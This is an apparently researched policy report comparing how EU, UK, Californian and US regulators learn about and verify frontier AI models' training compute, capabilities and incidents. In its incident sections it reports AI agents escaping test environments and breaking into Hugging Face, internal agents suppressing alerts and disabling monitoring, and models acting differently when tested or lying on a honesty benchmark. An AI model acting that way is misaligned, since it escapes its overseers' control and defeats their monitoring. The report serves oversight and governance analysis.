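OpenAI rates its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

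AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the two models could compromise a relatively secure network without human help, by routes that AISI had not planted. This matches part of OpenAI's description of the Critical level. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not rated Critical, failed the same test every time. The result is good evidence that the Astra models can work without guidance. It is weaker evidence about the range of targets they could attack, because one simulated network with nobody defending it cannot show that a model could break into "many" well-protected systems.

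Three months before AISI published its results, OpenAI had also accepted the rating and the stronger safeguards it required. An outside test is more useful to a regulator when the developer has rated its model as less dangerous.

OpenAI says that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, but the public did not see the report until two weeks after the model's release. AISI shared the findings with the prime minister before publication, probably soon enough to warn hospitals and banks. Neither OpenAI nor AISI seems to have said whether the findings changed anything about the release.

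### What the developer still controls

In return for early access, testers accept limits that a regulator with legal powers could challenge. A developer can offer a model for hacking tests but not for tests of its biological knowledge, supply a version that still refuses some questions, allow one week instead of four, or decline altogether. AISI's report covers only OpenAI's models, though AISI says it expects to test other companies' models in future. The reason may be an ordinary one, such as scheduling, but AISI could not have required other companies to submit their models.

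The developer also does not have to reveal its training compute. AISI can watch GPT-6.2 Astra solve a 15-hour task without learning whether OpenAI trained it with 10^26 or 10^27 operations. AISI does learn how much computation the model uses while running, which an EU compute estimate largely omits. The median run used 73.1 million tokens. A regulator might reasonably prefer the token count for judging what a model can do today, but would find the training compute more useful for predicting which company will have the next leading model.

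### Whether agreement works better than compulsion

Voluntary agreement has a better record so far than legal powers to demand access. AISI and CAISI have tested models and found things that the developers did not know, while the European Commission does not appear to have used its power to demand access. The Commission has also relied on agreement itself, confirming on 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers took effect, that Anthropic had agreed to give it access to Mythos, according to PPC Land (2026).

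A voluntary tester can also avoid the EU's legal disputes, because it does not have to establish that a model is on the market or that the research exemption does not apply. It can ask an engineer why a run failed and get an answer the same day, whereas a developer facing a possible fine has good reason to send every answer through its lawyers. OpenAI says its work with CAISI and AISI has brought quick feedback on weaknesses and led to stronger safeguards.

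AISI published unflattering results about GPT-6 Astra in September and still got access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. This gives some reassurance that a tester relying on a company's goodwill need not soften its findings to keep its access.

But this record comes from companies that chose to cooperate, and the EU's powers were only four months old in early December. Cooperation can also put a developer at a disadvantage, because if it delays its release by 30 days for testing and its rival does not, the rival gains a month in the market. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders have argued that common standards would let companies keep developing more capable models without penalising those that take more precautions.

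In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI goes further and asks governments to strengthen the public bodies that evaluate models before release and to require developers to secure their systems. Companies don't usually ask for more regulation of themselves, but OpenAI may, like firm B in the earlier example, gain from rules that cost its rivals more.

The American scheme may also be less voluntary than it appears. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the June order voluntary in form but points to the institutions it creates, including the NSA's benchmark and a government-run review period. After what happened to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a developer might well conclude that it could lose access to the market if it refused a review.

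Such pressure may produce cooperation, but it lacks the protections of a formal legal power. When the Commission demands access under Article 92, it must give its reasons and state the possible fines, whereas a developer dealing with Washington has to guess the consequences of refusing, under a framework it may never have seen. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to using "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

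Voluntary schemes also depend heavily on the government in office. Within a few months, CAISI lost two directors and stopped publishing its reviews, without any company breaking an agreement. A statute could require the centre to publish its reviews and make it harder for an administration to stop the testing quietly, though it would not guarantee good staff or enough money.

A power to compel access would add little where a company already sends AISI its models before release. It would matter when a developer refuses, or allows only the tests it expects to pass. Officials could still start with an informal request, and developers would have more reason to agree if they knew a formal demand could follow.

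## Checking whether the information is true

Even after reading a developer's documents and testing its model, a regulator has to decide how much of the developer's information to believe. Claims about training compute are easier to check than claims that a model lacks some dangerous ability, because a large training run leaves traces in electricity bills, chip purchases and cloud companies' records.

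### Checking a declared compute figure

A developer can mislead a regulator about compute by reporting too low a figure or by not reporting a training run at all. To catch low figures, Erben and colleagues would first compare the developer's compute estimate based on hardware with its estimate based on model size. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2, so they would treat only an implausible gap of more than a factor of 10 as evidence that the developer has broken the rules.

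A dishonest developer would presumably change both estimates so that they matched, but it could lie only as far as the estimates stayed plausible. Suppose a developer trains a model for 60 days on 10,000 of the chips in the worked example. At 40% utilisation, the training uses 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU's threshold. If the developer claimed 18% utilisation, the total would be 9.3 × 10^24, just below the threshold, and officials might find 18% low but believable. To bring the much larger run in the worked example below the threshold, a developer would have to claim under 3%, which is not believable, so the check works best on the largest models.

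Officials could also check the figure against energy use. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a description of the group's methods, calculates a cluster's power draw by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one uses. It then multiplies the result by 1.82 to include the rest of the servers, and by 1.08 to include cooling and other losses in the building. For 50,000 chips at 700 watts each, this comes to about 69 megawatts, or about 150,000 megawatt-hours over 90 days. An official could work back from a meter reading of that size to the 4.5 million chip-days the developer declared.

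The official would need to know what the reading covered. The example developer in the Model Documentation Form gave its energy use as 7.6 × 10^4 megawatt-hours, counting only the chips. An official who took this as the whole building's energy use would conclude that the developer had used half as many chip-days as it did. The reading also cannot show how much of the electricity went to training a model and how much to answering customers' questions in the same building.

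In October 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed an inquiry into the energy consumption of general-purpose models by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's aims on energy consumption data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company keeps its own records for billing and monitoring performance. They show how many chips the customer had, for how long, and how fast the connections between them were. A customer that had tens of thousands of closely connected chips for two months almost certainly trained a large model. The records give only an upper limit on training compute, because some of the chips may have been idle or doing other work. Data on the traffic between chips can make the estimate more precise.

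Erben and colleagues note that a determined developer could split its training among several cloud companies. The records are also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as they do at Google. The Commission's power to request information does not extend to cloud companies, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers obtain the records from their cloud companies and submit them as proof. The Commission should also be able to demand the developer's own copies of the invoices. A developer could forge those, but that would be much more serious than skewing an estimate of utilisation.

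### How far to trust outside estimates

Companies publish compute figures for few leading models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training compute among the subjects companies disclose least about. The index scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that this edition made several indicators harder to meet and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek.

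Some companies have become more secretive. Meta published a detailed account of how it trained Llama 3, including the chips it used and their efficiency, but released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Among developers of reasoning models, Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that only DeepSeek had published detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

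For the other models, outsiders have to estimate training compute. Epoch AI prefers to calculate the number of operations from a model's size and training data, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. It labels each entry in its database by confidence. There should be a 90% probability that a "confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31.

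The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Epoch AI's central figure is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the range runs from about 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. The lower figure is far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the upper figure is far above California's threshold for a frontier model. A regulator could not base a fine on such an estimate, but it could reasonably use one to decide which developers to ask for information.

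Outsiders can estimate training compute much more accurately if they know how many chips a developer used. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30% to 50%. The table applies this range to 50,000 of the chips in the worked example.

| Length of training | FLOP at 30% utilisation | FLOP at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 7.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 90 days | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
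| 120 days | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 |

The higher figure in each row is 1.7 times the lower one because the utilisation is unknown. If utilisation was in the typical range, someone could be fairly confident that a 90-day training run passed 10^26 FLOP, but a 60-day run could be above or below that level. Every figure in the table is well above the EU's threshold.

Officials can also estimate compute from a model's benchmark scores, though these estimates have large errors. Erben and colleagues suggest using them for spot checks on models that are supposedly well below the threshold. If a developer declared 10^24 FLOP for a model that scored as well as models trained with a hundred times more compute, officials would have good reason to ask how. The developer might have an honest explanation, such as distillation from a much larger model.

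### Training runs that nobody declares

A regulator can look for unreported training runs by starting with the short list of companies that have enough chips. Erben and colleagues describe "know your customer" rules, which would require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required American cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained highly capable models.

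A regulator could also keep a map of large computing clusters, using company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and electricity use. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. If all of them worked on one model at 40% utilisation, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours. The map would show that Meta had enough computing power to train such a model, but not whether it had done so.

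Most of the clusters are outside the EU, so the Commission would need help from other governments to learn much about them. Monitoring companies without their cooperation is also intrusive, and Erben and colleagues would use it only as a last resort, on high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud.

Researchers have proposed a more thorough solution, in which chips would log their own activity and inspectors would read the logs. This could expose false figures and hidden training runs. But Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology was not yet available, and that using it comprehensively would require governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world to cooperate.

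### What a low score means

Officials can usually verify that a model has an ability by looking at what it produced. If a model breaks into a simulated network, the network's records will show it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the test may not have brought it out. Testers can partly separate these explanations by giving the same test to a model or person already known to have the ability. If that model or person also fails, the test is probably flawed. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

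A low score can also become outdated when someone gives the model better tools, better prompts or more computing time. A dispute over Google's Gemini 3 illustrates the problem. On 12 February 2026, Google updated the model's "Deep Think" mode. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its safety framework to carry out a new evaluation when an update materially improves performance.

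The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, asked Google whether it had published one. According to the group's account in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that its additional safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

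In either case, the older evaluations might not have shown the risks of the updated version. If Google was right, the model was the same, but the new mode had more than doubled its score on a hard benchmark and might also have increased its dangerous capabilities. If the Midas Project was right, the evaluations described a different model. A regulator with access to the model could have determined who was right, but would still have needed to rerun the safety tests on the updated version.

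Developers also have an incentive to interpret doubtful results in their own favour. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said it created pressure to declare that the company's models lacked certain capabilities. Finding those capabilities could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments. Still, regulators should look most closely at results just below the point where a company's own policy would require burdensome action.

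### Evaluators and the scientific panel

A regulator has less reason to worry about selective reporting if outside evaluators send it their results directly. The evaluators can confirm a model's score and the conditions of the test. But their results apply only to the version they tested, so the regulator may have to repeat a few tests on the released product.

Evaluators who depend on developers for their income may be reluctant to upset them. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators should be, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

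Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The second ground could cover the very efficient model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, whose developer probably has no duty to notify anyone. The panel's remit includes model classification and evaluation methods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, so its members should be able to recognise an unusually capable model from published results.

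An alert gives officials a reasoned suspicion that they must then investigate. The panel has no power to inspect models itself, so it relies on its members' research, public evidence and any information the Commission requests for it. It first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, and does not appear to have issued an alert so far.

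### Employees and customers

Employees and contractors know things that no outside test can reveal, such as which results a company left out of its report. The AI Office's whistleblower tool lets them report anonymously in any EU language. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes a secure inbox where officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. This makes the tool much more useful than an anonymous letter, because officials can get the details they need for a formal request.

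A whistleblower's account is seldom enough to prove a breach. An engineer may know about one test but nothing about the rest of the safety case, and officials may struggle to judge whether an anonymous source is reliable. Employees may also stay quiet for fear of losing their jobs. The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower protection directive, but many employees of frontier developers work in the United States, where the directive may be little help. California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

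Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2). They must explain why they qualify, set out a reasoned case and sign the form, and they can attach evidence. They can confirm what documentation the developer gave them and how the model behaves in their product, but not much about training compute, because the Model Documentation Form gives them no figure for it. A company may also hesitate to accuse by name a supplier whose model its own product depends on.

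The AI Office also has a general complaints tool, but Help Net Security notes that it does not cover complaints about model developers' duties. A researcher with no professional connection to a developer therefore seems to have no formal channel for reporting that the developer has broken those duties. The researcher could still write to the AI Office or publish the evidence.

### Incident reports

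An incident can show that a model has an ability that tests missed, or that a safeguard does not work. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the incident showed that they could escape from their test environment. But a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing has happened. ECO reported that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports from companies but had no overall picture.

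Reports can also come late. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed escapes by their AI agents weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to lean towards transparency even when unsure whether an incident was significant.

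A developer can report only what it has noticed. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, points this out in a lawsuit described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company with this problem could send a regulator everything in its logs and still leave out incidents. Records from affected organizations, such as the logs of a company that an agent broke into, would help to identify the missing incidents.

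### Disputes over what developers have said

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". The law requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, and the Midas Project argued that the framework required special safeguards at this rating against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

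OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed the finding, but it also said it had no definitive test for it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

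Officials could settle the argument about wording by reading the framework. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read it and thought it was unambiguous. The argument about autonomy is harder to settle because there is no agreed test. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and it does not appear to have brought a case over the model.

xAI's compliance with its own framework was easier to check because the company had set a numerical limit. According to Gallagher, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Anyone could see that the score exceeded the limit and judge that explanation.

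A numerical limit can still give a false sense of precision. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Even on a test of 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would be about 3 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be 50% or higher.

Companies can also make their statements harder to challenge by promising less. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with the law. This document defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's stricter, more detailed safety policy remained voluntary. An auditor could truthfully confirm that Anthropic had followed the compliance document without learning whether it had followed the safety policy.

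These disputes all concern public documents. No similar dispute over a Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice seems to have become public, perhaps because outsiders cannot read the reports. If a report omitted something important, the AI Office would have to notice this itself or hear about it from an insider.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The most serious dispute so far is over what OpenAI has told California about its security incidents. Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. Around the end of that month, he served the company with a subpoena covering cybersecurity incidents and risks more broadly (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A separate coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General,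 *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He says the company withheld details of the full set of incidents it knows about. His office told the Los Angeles Times that the scope of the problem was unclear because OpenAI had not answered the office's detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

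According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by giving assurances that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He says there are 80 known incidents. News reports say his claims are based on California's consumer protection and public nuisance laws, which long predate SB 53.

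OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. He also said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. It is unclear from his reply whether OpenAI has given Bonta the documents Bonta requested, and no court appears to have ruled on that yet.

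The European Commission has also asked OpenAI how many incidents it has had. If confidentiality rules allow it, officials in Brussels and California could compare the company's answers. A large difference might only mean that the two authorities defined an incident differently, but the officials would know what to ask about next.

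## One model followed through each route

A regulator would learn about the model in the worked example, trained with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, on very different dates depending on the route. The calendar below is fictional but uses real rules, including those of the American reporting scheme that never took effect.

The developer assigns 50,000 chips to the model on 3 December 2026. Training starts on 1 February 2027, which is day 0, and ends on day 90. The developer's own engineers start using the model on day 120. Customers get it on day 210 (30 August), two months later than in the earlier version of the example. A major update follows on day 300.

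The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, has more than $500 million in annual revenue, and sells in both Europe and California. It has never before trained a model above the EU's threshold. As before, it has run its laboratory-planning test with only one attempt per task, and the model scored 10%. Ten attempts per task would raise the score to about 65%.

### When each regulator finds out

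The developer knows on day −60 that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP, so its notice must reach the Commission by day −46. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so if the developer declares 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the actual figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.1 × 10^26. The developer must then approve its Safety and Security Framework by day −18 and send it to the AI Office by about day −11. The Framework's forecast of when the developer will reach its next risk tier is the first information officials receive about capabilities.

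After that, the developer does not have to send the AI Office any test results until the Model Report on day 210, or day 231 if the Office accepts a delay. By day 210 the company's engineers have been using the model for three months.

Officials can fill this gap with an information request. If they send one on day 91 and allow 30 days for a reply, they get the measured compute total on day 121, along with any scores available after a month of post-training. They could also ask how the company will supervise the model during internal use. The Commission has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

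If the answers worried officials, they could consult the AI Board and demand access by day 140. With two weeks to set up access and 20 business days of testing, they would have results on day 182, four weeks before release. But this assumes that the Act lets the Commission test an unreleased model. If it had to wait until release on day 210 to demand access, it would get the results on day 252.

In California, a developer that reports on internal use at the end of each calendar quarter would send the state a summary on day 149. The summary might describe risks but include little information about the model. Under the federal order of June 2026, the developer could offer the government access to the model from day 160 if it planned to give it to trusted partners on day 190.

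Under the revoked American scheme, the developer would have reported the run in its quarterly email of 15 January, day −17. The next email, on 15 April, would have led to another round of questions. If the Bureau of Industry and Security had sent these questions the same day, the developer's answers would have been due on day 103 and could have included early red-team results.

| Route | Model's existence | Training compute | Capabilities |
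|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice | Day −46 | Day −46: 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP planned, within 30% | Nothing |
| EU Framework | Already known | No figure required | Day −11: forecast of risk tiers |
| EU information request, sent day 91 | Already known | Day 121: total from the developer's records | Day 121: scores so far, if officials ask for them |
| EU evaluation | Already known | Little without weights and code | Day 182 or 252: about 65% with ten attempts, give or take 9 points on 100 tasks |
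| EU Model Report | Already known | No figure required | Day 210 or 231: 10% with one attempt, with the method and samples |
| California | Day 149 for officials, day 210 for the public | Day 210: more than 10^26 | Day 149: summary of internal-use risks. Day 210: summary of the developer's assessment |
| US voluntary access | Day 160, if the developer volunteers | Nothing | Days 160–190: hacking ability, tested directly |
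| Revoked US scheme | Day −17 | Day −17: more than 10^26, with details on request | Day 103: early red-team results |

Only the evaluation would produce the ten-attempt score, and only if the testers thought to allow ten attempts.

Suppose the update on day 300 adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.9 × 10^26. The developer must update its Model Report before customers get the new version. California requires a new transparency report if the update substantially modifies the model, but readers of that report would still learn only that total training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP. The revoked American scheme would not have covered the extra training, because it counted each run separately. The results of any test the Commission finished on day 182 would now apply to an older version of the model.

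### A capable model just under the threshold

Suppose a very efficient developer reaches the same capabilities with 2,500 chips over the same 90 days. Its training compute is about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer sends no notice, and the Code does not require a Framework or a Model Report for a model outside the systemic-risk class. California's law doesn't cover the model, and the revoked American scheme wouldn't have covered it either.

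The European Commission would probably learn about this model on day 210, at the same time as everyone else. The AI Office could then request its technical documentation, and the scientific panel could send an alert if outside tests showed unusual ability. If the panel sent an alert on day 240 and the Commission designated the model on day 270, the developer's heavier duties would begin that day. The update on day 300 would be the first version released under those duties.

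The US government could learn about this model through voluntary testing from day 160, since the June order has no compute threshold. But the developer would have to volunteer, and the White House framework would exclude the model if the developer planned to make its weights public. If it published the weights on day 210, nobody could recall them by the time the AI Office designated the model.

A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below the thresholds in California's law and the old federal scheme, but its training compute would be nine times the EU's threshold, so every European route would still apply in the same way.

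### A model that never leaves the company

If the developer cancels the release and keeps the original model for its own engineers, no duty tied to release applies. The AI Office gets no Model Report and the public gets no transparency report. There is also no obvious date for access under the American order, since there is no release to count back from.

The EU notice might still arrive on day −46 if the developer was planning a release at that point. A developer that never planned a release could argue that it had nothing to notify, and the Commission would then have to show that internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

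California would still receive the quarterly summary on day 149, so this is one case where the state has a better route than the EU. The old federal scheme would have been better still, because the federal government would have received the same information on the same days as for a released model.

If the company had other models on the EU market, the AI Office could ask about the hidden model too, but it would first need a reason to suspect that the model existed. An employee could alert the office through the whistleblower tool. Companies that build on a model have a separate complaints channel, but it would not help here because none of them would have the hidden model.

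The question is becoming more pressing as developers use AI to do AI research, because a model doing that work could stay inside a company for a long time. Uuk reports that at a meeting of the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November, the AI Office presented a review of technological developments that included the automation of AI research.

### A developer that has not signed the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

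If the developer in the example had not signed, its notice would still be due on day −46, because that duty comes from the Act itself. The Commission could still send a request on day 91 and demand access for testing. The American routes would not change.

The AI Office would lose the forecast on day −11 and the guaranteed delivery of test results on day 210. It could get most of the results by requesting them, but it would have to choose the date, write the questions and justify any that went beyond the required documentation. For instance, it could send a second request on day 180 with a deadline of day 209. The company could ask for more time, and officials busy with another model might forget to send the request.

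Refusing to sign therefore moves work from the company to the regulator. The extra requests that non-signatories can expect move some of it back.

### What the routes cost developers

The notice takes little work, but meeting all the EU duties takes more preparation. According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first requests showed that it expected developers to have checked whether their models were general-purpose and posed systemic risk, drafted the documentation and appointed a representative. It also expected them to have signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters.

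The abandoned American rule would have taken an estimated 333 hours a year, or about 83 hours per quarterly report, which is roughly a week's work for two people. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for a Model Report. It must take much longer to write, although a careful developer would have run most of the tests in it anyway.

An evaluation uses little computation. Running the 500-million-token test from the earlier example on a model with a trillion active parameters would take around 10^21 FLOP, which the training cluster performs in about 50 seconds. The larger burdens are the time engineers spend setting up secure access and answering the testers' questions, and the risk of a leak.

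The legal risk is harder to estimate. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law-firm commentary, lists both fines and corrective measures among the Commission's powers. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until a company could prove compliance might hurt more than a fine.

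Whether he is right depends on how long the order lasts. A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If the model earned it €2.5 billion a year in the EU, a suspension would cost about €6.8 million a day in lost sales and would match the fine after 88 days. A shorter suspension would cost less than the fine, unless customers moved to a rival and stayed there.

Experience with the Digital Services Act also suggests that early fines are unlikely. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Christoph notes that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Under the AI Act, a developer may also avoid a fine by offering commitments to address a systemic risk. The Commission can make those commitments binding and then declare that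 it sees no grounds for further action.

A developer that contests a fine will also need outside help, because the European Commission's implementing regulation normally allows only a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read the unredacted file. The developer's own engineers, who know the model best, would see a version with other people's confidential information removed.

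California's requirements expose the developer to much less financial risk, and voluntary access carries no formal penalty. In the example, voluntary access need not delay the release, because the government can test the model while the developer finishes its own work.

### What the routes cost regulators

One official can read a notice in a few minutes. Judging a Model Report requires staff who know how models fail tests, and running an evaluation requires staff who can build the tests.

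In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, while another news report gave a total of about 125. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team 38. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36, while Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so they should be well prepared to examine a model's hacking ability but might need outside biologists to judge the laboratory-planning test.

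Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The office's 145 staff include people who do other work. Even if everyone in its compliance and safety teams supervised models, that would be 72 people, less than half the recommended number.

The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for its new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. That would bring the two teams to 110 if all the new staff joined them. Parliament approved the budget on 25 November. It is unclear whether the posts have been funded, because The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* lists the main increases but doesn't mention the AI Office.

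The office has grown fairly quickly. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) reports that it had about 85 staff in December 2024, only about 30 of whom worked on implementing the Act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, wanted more than 200 people in the two units responsible by the end of 2025. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, nearly two years later, he still found enforcement "not on the level" he would like.

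The number of models will probably grow faster than the staff. If the forecast of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 is right, the present safety team would have between three and eight models per member. Testing makes the shortage worse. If an evaluation occupied six people for eight weeks, from the first draft of the decision to the final report, a third of the safety team working only on evaluations could complete about 13 a year.

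The AI Office is also short of money. Britain's AI Security Institute began with £100 million, more than double the Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025. Outside experts can help, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and the Commission will compete with developers for them.

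Enforcement can also provoke political backlash. Soares reports that when the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Officials might reasonably expect a similar reaction to a fine under the AI Act, so they have a reason to prefer requests and dialogue even where a fine would be lawful.

### Who prefers which route

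Leading developers seem to prefer routes with predictable timing and content. Six of them signed the whole Code, which commits them to extensive Model Reports but lets them choose many of the tests. In the United States, leading AI executives have endorsed self-regulation. OpenAI has also asked for stronger public testing and common standards, so it may object mainly to being tested when other companies are not.

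Other businesses have worried more about the rules as a whole than about any one route. In July 2025, about fifty European companies, including Airbus, Lufthansa and BNP Paribas, asked the EU to delay the Act by two years, according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* (2025). They accepted its principles but called the regulations "unclear, overlapping, and increasingly complex", and pointed out that the Code was still unpublished a month before the duties for general-purpose models began. Legislators later postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but kept the enforcement date for models, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

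Smaller technology companies have a different interest, since many depend on models they did not build. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents such companies in Europe, complained to Soares that Europe had responded with "silence". It clearly wanted the authorities to do more, but it did not ask for a particular kind of information.

Safety organisations mostly favour routes that check what developers say about themselves. In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They urged the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. Uuk, whose newsletter the Future of Life Institute publishes, reports that they also want the EU to be able to verify compute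 figures and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

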